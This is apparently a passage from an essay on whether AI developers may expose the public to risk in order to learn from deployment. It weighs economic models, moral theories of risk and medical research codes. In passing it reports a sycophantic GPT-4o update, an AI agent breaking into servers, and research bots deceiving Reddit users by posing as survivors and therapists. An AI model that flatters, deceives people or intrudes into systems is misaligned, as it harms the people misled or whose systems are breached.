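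*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes instead that the first users tested provide the most information. In its model, a test on a fraction *f* of the number of people needed for certainty yields information with probability *f* to the power α, where α is less than 1. If α is one half, a test on 1 per cent of that number has a 10 per cent chance of being informative, and a test on 25 per cent has a 50 per cent chance. Under this assumption, some limited testing is always worthwhile when a system is too risky for immediate full release but the developer could still withdraw it. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 restricted access to Claude Mythos so that the company could learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

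This assumption is more realistic for frequent faults. But a small test may miss rare ones, such as a failure that affects one conversation in a million, and for those Gans's version is closer to the truth. Neither model includes the developer's choice of what to measure, which is what went wrong in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

### From ordinary damage to catastrophe

In Gans's model, the planner learns about a harm in order to avoid more of the same harm. The argument about alignment is more ambitious, because the lesson is supposed to help prevent a catastrophe. The lesson is worth more than the harm if

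(*r* − *a*) × *L* > *H*.

Here *H* is the harm the release does now, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, *r* is how much the lesson lowers the chance of catastrophe, and *a* is how much the release raises that chance, if at all, by speeding up dangerous development. The formula leaves out the product's ordinary benefits, which may justify a release on their own.

Suppose a release leads to 100 deaths, and what developers learn from it cuts the chance of losing 100 million lives by one in 100,000. That cut saves 1,000 lives on average, ten times the number lost. A cut of one in a million would break even.

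Now suppose that the release also attracts money and competitors, so that dangerous systems arrive before anyone is ready for them, and that this raises the chance of catastrophe by two in 100,000. After subtracting the benefit of the lesson, the chance still rises by one in 100,000. On average, the release then leads to another 1,000 deaths on top of the first 100, even though developers learned a real lesson and applied it. If the acceleration raised the chance of catastrophe by just nine in a million, expected deaths would be the same with or without the release.

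There is some reason to fear that *a* is the larger number. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In his main scenario, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the monthly danger from its models every 2.9 months. At that rate, a month of such work would cut a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. To make up for the loss of one such month, a release would have to teach enough to cut the chance by the same amount, which is 2,000 times the cut in the example above.

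That comparison holds only if a laboratory spends the month on safety, which few would do unless someone made them. It also relies on a guess about how productive safety research is. Li Gan chose that estimate to match judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he stresses that nobody has measured it.

His results do show how valuable extra time could be if safety research is productive. At full speed, the scenario has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The laboratory could instead do safety research first and follow the same development path later. Because computing power keeps growing, the laboratory would then need a smaller share of it to match the original pace and could use the rest for more safety research. Even at the lowest research productivity that allows this plan to meet its safety limit and deadline, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers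 lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

Li Gan's model assumes that all safety knowledge comes from research and none from customers' use, so it can't show whether release itself teaches anything. Delay still carries risk in his model. He separates the danger of having an AI system in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause in development removes only the second danger. If the systems already in use are dangerous, slower progress means more months of exposure to them.

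The value of *r* is also easy to exaggerate, because it should include only what release adds to other ways of learning. If closed tests could have achieved nine-tenths of the one-in-100,000 cut without hurting anyone, the release would account for only the remaining one in a million. That would save 100 lives on average, the same number lost because of the release. OpenAI's flattering update would do badly by this standard.

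A lack of disasters can also mislead people about the risk. In Gans's model, a quiet period is good news because a harmful system would probably have done visible harm by then. But if only a stronger system could cause the catastrophe, the weaker one could not have revealed the danger, so the planner should leave µ unchanged. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, observe that when harms are rare and extreme, people grow more optimistic as long as nothing happens. In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the same economists say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI was premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Their point is fair, but it applies only to the systems that developers have built since 2023.

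Nobody can measure a change of one in 100,000 in the chance of a catastrophe, or even be sure of its direction. Higher stakes make this worse. With 8 billion lives at risk, a release that kills 100 people has to lower the chance of catastrophe by only one in 80 million to save as many lives, on average, as it takes. Almost any hope of learning something then seems enough to justify the harm, but so does almost any fear of speeding up development seem enough to rule it out. There is also the separate question of whether stakes so large can justify any harm at all. The formula is still useful for questioning a developer. If a company can't say what it expects to learn, why it can't learn it without the public, and how it will avoid speeding up its rivals, it has given no reason to think that *r* is larger than *a*.

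### Who decides, and who bears the harm

Gans's planner counts every benefit and injury, while a company counts only its revenue and the damage it has to pay for. If a firm in his example collected the whole benefit but bore only a quarter of the damage, the same rule would have it release the system at any µ up to about 0.88, whereas the planner would stop at 0.32. If it bore less than a fifth, it would keep selling the system even after proving it harmful, because the benefit it collected would exceed the damage it paid for. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the new technology too fast.

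The obvious remedy is to make firms liable for the harm they cause. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance, because a firm that expects to pay for harm considers the risk from the start.

Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability would work if developers shared the rest of society's beliefs about the risks and could pay in full. But they expect developers to be more optimistic than everyone else. An optimistic firm underestimates what it will owe, and no firm can pay more than it has. A tax on the expected harm would need to reflect what the developer really believes, and developers would have a reason to misreport their beliefs to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that when the risk is high, a regulator should require a test on a limited number of people and use the results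 to decide whether the developer may sell the system widely.

Gans's argument is the stronger one when harms are modest and courts can trace them to a firm that can pay. Liability is a weak deterrent to catastrophe, because no company could afford the damages and there might be no court left to award them. Testing and approval also have a weakness, which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found in an earlier version of their paper. In that version, the developer also chooses how novel to make the system. Once the developer has built something riskier than society would have wanted, the regulator can only decide what to do with the finished product.

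Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works even when the regulator doesn't know what a firm has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. In their model, people learn both by scaling up the technology and by waiting, and nobody can scale it back down. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee caps how far the firm may go in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. A firm that goes slower than the cap does so because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and the public benefits from that caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap and who should set it.

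The models add up gains and losses across people, which many philosophers reject, and they don't settle who gets hurt. Guerreiro and colleagues note that in their model, payments between people could produce any desired distribution. A payment might compensate a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into, but it can't compensate the 100 people who die in the alignment example. When people can't stop using AI and µ is 0.20, the best choice in Gans's model is half of full use, so half the population takes the risk while the other half waits to see what happens to them. The calculation doesn't determine who is in each half or whether they consented.

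## May people be put at risk for the benefit of others?

An invented case helps compare what the main moral theories imply about a release that kills some people and saves others. A company releases an AI system that exposes 100 million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, so about 100 of them will probably die. What the company learns will later save 1,000 other people, on average. In a variant, the 100 expected deaths are among 10,000 vulnerable people, who each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying. Both versions leave out any other benefits to the product's users.

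In her essay "Imposing Risks" (1985), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She claims both that it was permissible to turn on the stove and that she ought not to have caused the death. One objection is that both claims can't be true, because turning on the stove was how she caused the death. But the first seems right before the accident, when her neighbour faces only a tiny risk, and the second seems right afterwards, when her neighbour is dead. Philosophers disagree about risk partly because some judge an act before its outcome and others judge it afterwards.

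### Adding up expected deaths

People who go by expected value multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the act with the highest total. They would approve both versions of the release, since each saves 900 lives on balance. They would also rank the two versions equally, because the total doesn't depend on who bears the risk.

The usual argument for this method is that it saves the most lives in the long run. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance variations even out, so the law will actually save about 100 people a year. The same is true in the invented case, where the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 70 and 130, provided that each person's risk is independent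 of everyone else's.

The benefit may not average out over many decisions. As in the earlier alignment example, the lesson may have only a one-in-100,000 chance of saving 100 million people, while the deaths are close to certain. Hansson notes that some events, such as a nuclear war, are too large to average out even if people made every decision by expected value. Someone may still think the gamble is worth taking, but they can't defend it as a policy that reliably saves lives.

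We also can't safely assume that the harms are independent, because copies of an AI system share the same flaws. Suppose one flaw would kill either all 100 million people or nobody. Each person's risk is still one in a million and the expected toll is still 100, but the release now carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 100 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) mentions the common criticism that expected value leaves no room for extra caution about large disasters. For example, if all deaths count equally, minimizing expected deaths means preferring a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths to a 1-in-1,000 chance of one.

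Hansson's own objection is about fairness. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can fix it. If he goes in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying. If the managers vent the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.001 chance of dying, which means ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman has the better expected value, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Refusing means about nine more expected deaths, and many people will find that too many. The variant of the release is easier to object to than sending the repairman, because it has the same expected toll as the original, so someone can choose to spread the risk without adding any expected deaths.

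### A right not to be put at risk

One objection to this arithmetic is that people have a right not to be killed, and saving ten others doesn't cancel it. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of harm would still violate such a right. If any chance does, both versions of the release are forbidden, but so is driving, which slightly raises the risk of death for everyone nearby, and so is nearly everything else people do. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. An account from Stockholm University describes two solutions that Nozick considered: banning all risky acts, or allowing them and compensating anyone whose rights they turn out to violate. Neither is entirely satisfactory, and in this case compensation would come too late for anyone killed.

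People have a right not to be exposed to some risks, as well as a right not to be harmed. Suppose a man breaks into a house and plays Russian roulette on someone asleep. The gun doesn't fire, and the sleeper never finds out. The philosopher Martin Smith observes that a third party could use even extreme force to prevent such an act, and that the state could punish the person afterwards. Both are hard to explain if the victim had no right at stake.

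Thomson argued that avoiding paralysis would require a threshold between risks that infringe a right and risks that don't. If the threshold is one in 10,000, for example, the company may expose 100 million people to a one-in-a-million risk but may not expose 10,000 people to a one-in-a-hundred risk. Many people would share that verdict, but the threshold is hard to justify. Nozick pointed out that on the traditional view of rights, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum size for the harm, it is unclear why there should be a minimum for its probability.

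Smith also argues against risk thresholds with a low-risk version of Russian roulette. If the man's gun has a million chambers, the sleeper faces exactly the same risk as each person in the original case, yet he still wrongs her. So whether someone may impose a risk depends on their reason as well as the size of the risk, and the company at least has a serious reason.

Small risks also add up. After 10,000 releases like the original one, a person exposed to all of them would have faced a total risk of just under one in a hundred, about the same as each person in the variant. A company that releases a long series of systems can't justify each release separately and ignore the total risk.

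### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk, then asks when other considerations override it. Allowing any risk that someone else's benefit outweighs is too permissive, because a factory could then poison its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gained enough. A rule that each person must gain from each risk she bears is too strict. Other residents of Stockholm gain nothing from a particular stranger's driving, so any one of them could stop the traffic.

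However, people do gain from an arrangement that lets them all drive. They can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, each of two factories may endanger people who use only the other's products, so that each group bears a risk that benefits the other. Hansson adds that the exchange must be fair, because otherwise a lower class could do all the dangerous work and end up barely better off than with no society at all. His final rule is that we may expose someone to a risk only within a fair "social system of risk-taking" from which she herself benefits.

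Taken alone, even the original release breaks this rule, since the people exposed to the risk get nothing and others benefit from what is learned. It could satisfy the rule as part of a longer exchange, in which the people who bear a risk today benefit from lessons learned when others were put at risk. A one-in-a-million risk is small enough to make that plausible.

But the exchange has to work between generations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism notes that later generations can't do anything for earlier ones. If the 1,000 people saved by the lesson live much later, they can't compensate the people who died for it. At best, each group can be compensated by lessons from earlier groups. The first people to face a new technology have no such lessons, so they would need some other benefit.

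In the variant, 10,000 people bear all the risk, much like Hansson's lower class. To make up for a one-in-a-hundred chance of death, the system would have to give those people a very large benefit. It might do so if they were seriously ill and it could help treat their illness, but ordinary convenience would be far from enough.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and its weak point is the word "system". A company could describe almost any risk as part of the system of modern technology, from which nearly everyone gains. The rule is more useful for making the company justify exposing a particular person to the risk, whereas expected value only requires it to show that the risk is worth taking.

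### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists make the same demand central to morality. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time and don't add them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. When the outcome is uncertain, they must decide whether to compare the objections people have beforehand (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post).

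Johann Frick defends the ex ante view, which Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* using one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it, although about 1,000 children will die, because it gave every child better prospects. He would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whom doctors could already name, because those children would face certain death so that others could keep the use of a leg.

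The release is a harder case because the exposed people can only lose, so their objections must be compared with the claims of those who stand to gain. In the original case, each exposed person's objection is a millionth as strong as an objection to certain death, and in the variant it is a hundredth as strong. The strength of the opposing claims depends on how many people share the lesson's benefit, a number that doesn't enter the expected-value calculation.

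| People who share the 1,000 expected lives saved | Fall in each person's risk of death | Original: 1 in a million | Variant: 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The original release passes the test only if fewer than a billion people share the benefit, and the variant passes only if fewer than 100,000 do. A lesson that makes the whole world slightly safer therefore fails in both versions, even though it saves ten people for each one who dies. The test is even stricter if an objection to being killed counts for more than a claim to be saved.

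Frick accepts a similar result on a small scale. He would rescue one trapped miner instead of using the money to cut the risk of death for 100 others from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which would save two people on average. When the same risk reduction would cover 1,000 other miners, saving 20 people on average, he concedes that his view goes too far and that contractualists need to consider the total loss of life as well. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, likewise concludes that ex ante contractualism captures many intuitions about helping those most at risk but may not be a complete ethics of risk. That seems right, since the view explains well why the variant is worse than the original but is a poor guide to the value of a widely shared benefit.

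A deeper problem with judging people's prospects beforehand is that those prospects depend on what somebody knows. Suppose the 10,000 vulnerable people are scattered among 100 million users and nobody can tell who they are. As far as anyone knows, each user has a one-in-10,000 chance of being vulnerable and, if so, a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying, which makes each user's risk of death one in a million. Everyone's prospects in the variant are now the same as in the original, although the same people are in the same danger as before.

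Rüger argues this point with an example of 26 hostages in boxes. A villain will either shoot one hostage dead or leave the other 25 slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If the boxes are transparent and everyone can see who would die, a contractualist must protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain kills the unknown person and 9.52 if he disfigures the others, so an ex ante contractualist must let him shoot. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter.

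Frick partly answers this with a related vaccine case, in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks doctors may go ahead without the test because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend to find out. By the same reasoning, a company that could cheaply identify its vulnerable users can't treat them as anonymous. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, goes further and would discount people's objections only for objective risk, not for anyone's ignorance of who will be harmed. To the extent that the vulnerable users' risk really is one in a hundred, Steuwer's view treats the hidden variant like the open one, and it removes the company's incentive to avoid finding out who is vulnerable.

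Ex post contractualists consider the objections people would have once the outcome is known. Somebody will almost certainly die in both versions, and that person's objection is just as strong whether her risk was one in a million or one in a hundred, so they treat the two versions alike. But if the company doesn't release the system, somebody else will die because the lesson wasn't learned, and that person's objection is equally strong. Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break such ties, which favours the release, since 1,000 people would die without it and 100 would die with it.

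This assumes that the lesson will save about 1,000 people. Rüger argues that ex post contractualists should also consider the chance that enough people will die to change the verdict. If the lesson has only a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, there will almost certainly be 100 dead people with an objection and nobody whom the lesson saved. On this reading, ex post contractualists should forbid both versions. That is the opposite of the choice with the higher expected value, though the average number of lives saved hasn't changed.

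Driving is also hard to justify on the ex post view. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on contractualism imagines Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. Looking back, he would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, and the inconvenience to any other person would not have been as bad as his death. Judged beforehand, allowing driving was a good bet for him. But on the ex ante view it is hard to justify air travel to Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with it and lives under a flight path, because it makes his prospects worse from the start. The most promising reply is that he too gains from living in a society where people may pursue their own ways of life, even at some small risk to others. That reply is close to Hansson's fair exchange, and it is equally hard to extend to a risk of one in a hundred.

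In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. This would make the variant worse than the original while recognizing that the people who die in the original have an objection. It would also help explain why compensation is owed after a death. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. On that view, if the risk was justifiable to Bob when he ran it, nothing that happened later gives him a new complaint.

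### Does learning from a failure use the victim?

The argument so far hasn't depended on whether the company released its system in order to learn, but many philosophers think such reasons matter. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. For example, a tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will. On this doctrine, only the terror bomber necessarily does wrong.

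The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists the traditional conditions for causing harm in pursuit of a good. The act itself must be acceptable, the agent must not intend the harm, the harm must not be what produces the good, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. Plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. Michael Walzer argues that this means the agent must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit.

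The company in the invented case doesn't intend anyone's death. It is harder to say whether the harm produces the good. If engineers find the fault through near misses and complaints, the deaths contribute nothing to what they learn. But if 1,000 people survive because engineers studied 100 deaths, the deaths did produce the good.

Learning from a death is not wrong in itself. An air-crash investigator saves lives by studying how passengers died, and she doesn't use anyone, because the crash was no part of her plan. Similarly, a company that had enough reason to release its product apart from what it would learn, and studies the failures afterwards, is using a harm it didn't seek. The invented company is different because its only justification for the release is what it will learn. If it can learn this only from deaths, its plan depends on them, however much it would regret each one.

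*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) distinguishes direct from indirect agency. An agent acts directly when he deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed through it, even if he doesn't want the harm. One of Quinn's pairs of cases is about doctors who face a new disease and can't treat everyone. In the first case, they concentrate on the patients who are easiest to cure, and the rest die. In the second, they leave some patients untreated in order to study the disease, and expect to save more people in the long run. The doctors in the second case are using the patients they leave untreated, even though the disease kills them.

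By Quinn's standard, a company that releases a system to see how it fails with real users acts directly towards those users, because it needs them to take part and some of them die as a result. It acts only indirectly towards a bystander if the system happens to harm them and the company learns nothing from their presence. Harming the bystander may seem worse, since the bystander had even less choice. Quinn's standard is compatible with this, because it describes one reason why a harm may be hard to justify, and the bystander can object on other grounds.

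Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but only by a greater benefit. Saving ten people for each death might or might not be enough. In the variant, much depends on whether the company can learn its lesson without the vulnerable people. If it can, the duty to minimise harm requires it to keep them out, which would prevent all 100 expected deaths. If it can't, for example because the fault appears only in their conversations, their position is very close to that of Quinn's untreated patients.

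Quinn aimed in part to stop people from describing their intentions too conveniently. The company might say that it intended only to collect records of failures, and that the deaths they recorded were a side effect. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if people intend only what is strictly necessary to their plans, the traditional doctrine will permit almost anything. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, in *Quinn on Double Effect*, open with a Talmudic saying that nobody can cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. Quinn's definition blocks such excuses because it depends on whether the agent meant to involve the victims, not on whether he meant to harm them.

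Others doubt that an agent's reasons can make an act wrong. Suppose two companies release identical products with identical risks, one to serve its customers and the other to gather data. If the first company's users haven't been wronged, it is hard to see why the second company's have. Reibetanz (1998) makes a related objection to Quinn in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, arguing that people can do seemingly permissible things for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable.

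The difference between the two companies is more likely to show after the release, because a company that wants data has a motive to let a failure continue. Frances Kamm asks whether a city may let its ambulances speed if this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people think it may, but they also think the city may not forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see, even if the five patients inside would die as a result. Similarly, even if the company was right to release the system, it must step in once it sees that a particular person is in danger, however much it could have learned by watching.

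### What can stand in for consent?

Quinn thought direct agency was hard to justify because it presumes that the victim is available for someone else's purposes. Consent removes that objection because a volunteer has made herself available. It can make cutting someone surgery rather than assault, but it doesn't reduce the physical danger.

How consent does so is less obvious. Hurtig points out that the reasons for and against an act exist before anyone consents to it, and finds it puzzling that mere agreement could add or remove any. One answer is that consent removes the complaint that somebody else made the decision, but leaves the danger unchanged. If all 100 million people knowingly agreed to the release, none of them could say that the company had decided for them, but the release would still be foolish if the lesson were worthless. Consent covers only the person who gives it and the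 risk she understands, which is why researchers who experiment on people normally have to obtain it from each one.

Hansson thinks a complex society can't make every risk depend on actual consent, because each person could then veto what others do. Even if only one person in a million refused, about 100 people would refuse in the original case, and any one of them could stop the release. Asking 10,000 people is much easier. If the company knows who would bear the risk, it therefore has the least excuse for not seeking their consent when the risk is most concentrated, which is also when consent matters most.

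Scanlon offers a weaker substitute for consent, the chance to avoid a risk. In his example, city officials have to move hazardous waste, which will release some dangerous chemicals, and they warn everyone to stay indoors. A resident who ignores the warnings and climbs the fence hasn't consented to lung damage, but the officials gave her an adequate chance to avoid it. Most people would prefer this policy to moving the waste in secret, even if secrecy led to fewer injuries, because it treats residents as adults who can make their own decisions. Warnings and a real way to opt out would help justify the risks the company imposes in the same way. They wouldn't help justify risks to people whom the system can harm even if they don't use it.

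We could also ask what people *would* agree to. David Enoch describes an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors may give it to her although she can't consent, and it seems to matter that she would have. Her hypothetical consent is easy to rely on because the transfusion is for her own good and nobody can ask her. It is harder to rely on in the invented case, where the people exposed to the risk are awake and can be asked, and the lesson will be used to save somebody else.

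Enoch also distinguishes two things people may want from consent. They may want what happens to them to fit their own deepest values, and they may want the final say. Hypothetical consent can help with the first, since someone who cares a great deal about making AI safe might look back on the risk she ran and endorse it. But it can't give her the final say, because somebody else made the decision.

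A more ambitious approach is to imagine people choosing rules before they know who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that they would consider themselves equally likely to hold any position in society and would choose the highest expected benefit. They would then accept both versions of the release, since each of them would be ten times as likely to be saved as to die. The philosopher John Rawls assumed that they would not know any probabilities, and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Under that rule, the ten-to-one ratio would not affect their choice. What people would agree to therefore depends on the rule for handling risk that the philosopher assumes, and Hansson concludes that we can't use the imagined agreement to decide which rule to use.

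Even if we can soundly infer that some people would consent to a risk, we may not be able to infer it for everyone. *Risk, Consent, and Externalities* argues that such inferences are possible in some cases, but only among people who share an adequate "basic structure", roughly the institutions that distribute rights and burdens among them. A driver and a pedestrian in the same city share courts, roads and taxes, but a company may share very little with a person on another continent whom its system endangers.

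Real collective decisions have an advantage over imaginary ones because people can argue, vote and change their minds. A legislature that allows driving doesn't obtain each resident's consent, but it can hold everyone to a rule that exposes them all to much the same risk. It could authorise the original release in the same way. The voters would be accepting a one-in-a-million risk for themselves as well as others, so they would have a reason to ask whether the lesson was worth the risk.

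A vote has much less authority in the variant. If all 100 million people vote, the 10,000 vulnerable ones make up only 0.01 per cent of the electorate, and the rest can accept the danger on their behalf at no risk to themselves. The vote would be fairer if the majority first offered the 10,000 protection, a way out or a benefit large enough that most of them would choose the risk. If the company can't find terms they would accept, the majority's approval is a poor reason to go ahead.

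## Should releasing an AI system follow the rules for experiments on people?

Medical researchers put some people at risk so that others can benefit from what they learn. They have to follow rules that courts, governments and professional bodies wrote after earlier researchers abused their subjects, and a majority vote doesn't entitle them to impose the risk. A company that releases an AI system partly to learn from its failures is doing something similar, which raises the question of what the same rules would require of it.

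### What the research codes require

*The Nuremberg Code* comes from the judgment in the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first rule makes the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential". Nobody may obtain consent by force or deceit, and the subject must understand the experiment's purpose, duration and possible harms. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent.

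The second rule of *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) is that an experiment must yield useful results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". In the preamble, the judges noted that defenders of experiments on people justified them on this ground. OpenAI similarly argues that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory. But a company that relies on this argument has to show that exposing the public was the only way to learn what it learned from a release.

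Two further rules let the subject end the experiment if continuing seems impossible to them, and require the scientist in charge to be prepared to end it on "probable cause" to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. A chatbot user can close the window, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off. But a developer that never looks for failures in long private conversations is unlikely to learn that they are hurting anyone, so it won't have probable cause to switch the model off.

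*The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979, rests on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to ask first whether they need human subjects at all, and to keep harm as small as possible. Justice forbids choosing people merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate. One of the commission's examples was the Tuskegee study, a real counterpart to Quinn's case of the untreated patients. Researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld effective treatment to avoid interrupting the project.

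The commission accepted that research may put people at risk, because avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful. It also accepted that benefits to others alone can sometimes justify the risk, as long as researchers protect the subjects' rights. The case for releasing AI systems early rests on a similar moral premise, but AI companies seldom meet the commission's condition.

### How much risk volunteers may accept

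In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease, for example to find out whether a vaccine works. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standards for such trials. Researchers must show that no other method would answer their question, and record the alternatives that failed. They must use the lowest dose that works, have medical care available, monitor the volunteers during and after the trial, and stop the infection from spreading to anyone outside it. Volunteers can leave at any time without penalty. Researchers may pay them for their time, but not so much that the money impairs their judgement.

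Research ethics allows a researcher to make a healthy person ill on purpose if that person consents, which is more than any AI company proposes to do to its users. Even with consent, the Nuremberg Code forbids an experiment when there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, with a possible exception for doctors who experiment on themselves.

Suppose that 100 volunteers each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a challenge trial. The chance that all of them survive is 99 per cent. In the invented release from the previous section, each of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance, and about 100 of them die. Each volunteer's risk is 100 times each user's, yet only the release is almost certain to kill someone. Read literally, the Code would allow the trial and forbid the release.

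That reading is awkward, because the Code would then allow each of 10,000 trials of this kind, even though together they would also kill about 100 people. A stronger reason to treat the two cases differently is that the volunteers knew what they were agreeing to, doctors had checked that they were fit to take part, and the researchers had protected everyone else. The release exposes each person to much less danger but has none of these safeguards.

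### Is a product launch research?

AI companies can reply that they are selling a useful product, so rules for research don't apply. The Belmont commission did separate research, which tests a hypothesis or contributes to "generalizable knowledge", from practice, in which a doctor treats a patient for that patient's own good and reasonably expects to succeed. A doctor who tries something new isn't automatically doing research, and a treatment can still be practice if it also benefits other people, as vaccination does.

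By this standard, a company that sells a translation tool and repairs the faults its customers report isn't doing research. An A/B test is different, because the company runs it to find something out. The argument for early release also fits the commission's definition of research well, because it depends on lessons from weak systems carrying over to stronger ones, and such lessons are generalisable knowledge. A company can avoid the label of research by saying that it only wants to improve its current product, but then it can't cite the safety of future systems as a reason for the release. The commission's general rule was that any activity with an element of research should undergo review.

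A footnote in the Belmont Report gives the companies a better reply. In it, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation", because the problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and left the subject to a later body. The report therefore supports an analogy with AI releases but doesn't settle whether they should follow the same rules. US rules on human subjects also apply mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, so a private company can often run a test that a university would have to submit for review.

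Two experiments show that this difference matters little to the people involved. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) discusses a study in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. It showed some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to test whether emotions spread between users. The researchers who ran the study argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy.

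In the second experiment, described by Sen and colleagues, University of Zurich researchers used AI bots to argue with people on a Reddit forum. The bots posted about 1,700 comments, and some bots posed as rape survivors or therapists. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and both its moderators and Reddit's officials condemned the study. If a company had run the same bots to make its product more persuasive, the people they deceived would have been no better off. Whether an activity counts as research is therefore a poor guide to whether the people it affects need protection, though it may determine which committee has to review it.

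### Asking millions of people

Another objection is that no company could obtain consent from everyone its system might affect. The philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, accepts this for new technologies in general. In a clinical trial, the risk usually falls on the person who agreed to it, but an explosion at a chemical plant can harm everyone nearby. The developer often can't identify everyone at risk. Even if it could, requiring their consent would give each of them the veto that Hansson objects to. People also can't give informed consent when nobody yet knows enough about the risks to inform them.

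These are good reasons not to require consent from every bystander, but they are much weaker for users, whom the company can ask through their accounts. People can also agree to a risk that nobody fully understands, if someone tells them that nobody does. The Belmont commission suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know to decide whether to help advance knowledge. A chatbot company could tell users that a model is new, that the company is still learning how the model fails and will study their conversations, and that they can keep using the older model. Most adults would understand that. Some would still click through without reading, but a real choice between two models would give users more control than terms of service do.

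Researchers can sometimes get permission to run a study without the subjects' consent. Sen and colleagues list the conditions in US rules: the study must involve no more than minimal risk, it must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, it must not be practicable with consent, and the researchers should inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate. A test of two button colours would easily qualify, but a new model that will talk to people who are thinking of suicide would not, because it exposes them to more than minimal risk. The Belmont commission also warned researchers not to confuse studies that disclosure would ruin with studies where it would only be inconvenient.

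The difficulty of asking everyone for consent is a reason to begin with people who can be asked, and to find another way to protect those who can't. For them, van de Poel proposes approval by a democratically legitimate body, and safeguards against a majority sacrificing a minority for its own benefit.

### Sixteen conditions for an experiment on society

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of its use to judge its benefits and risks. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting, which is also the idea behind iterative deployment.

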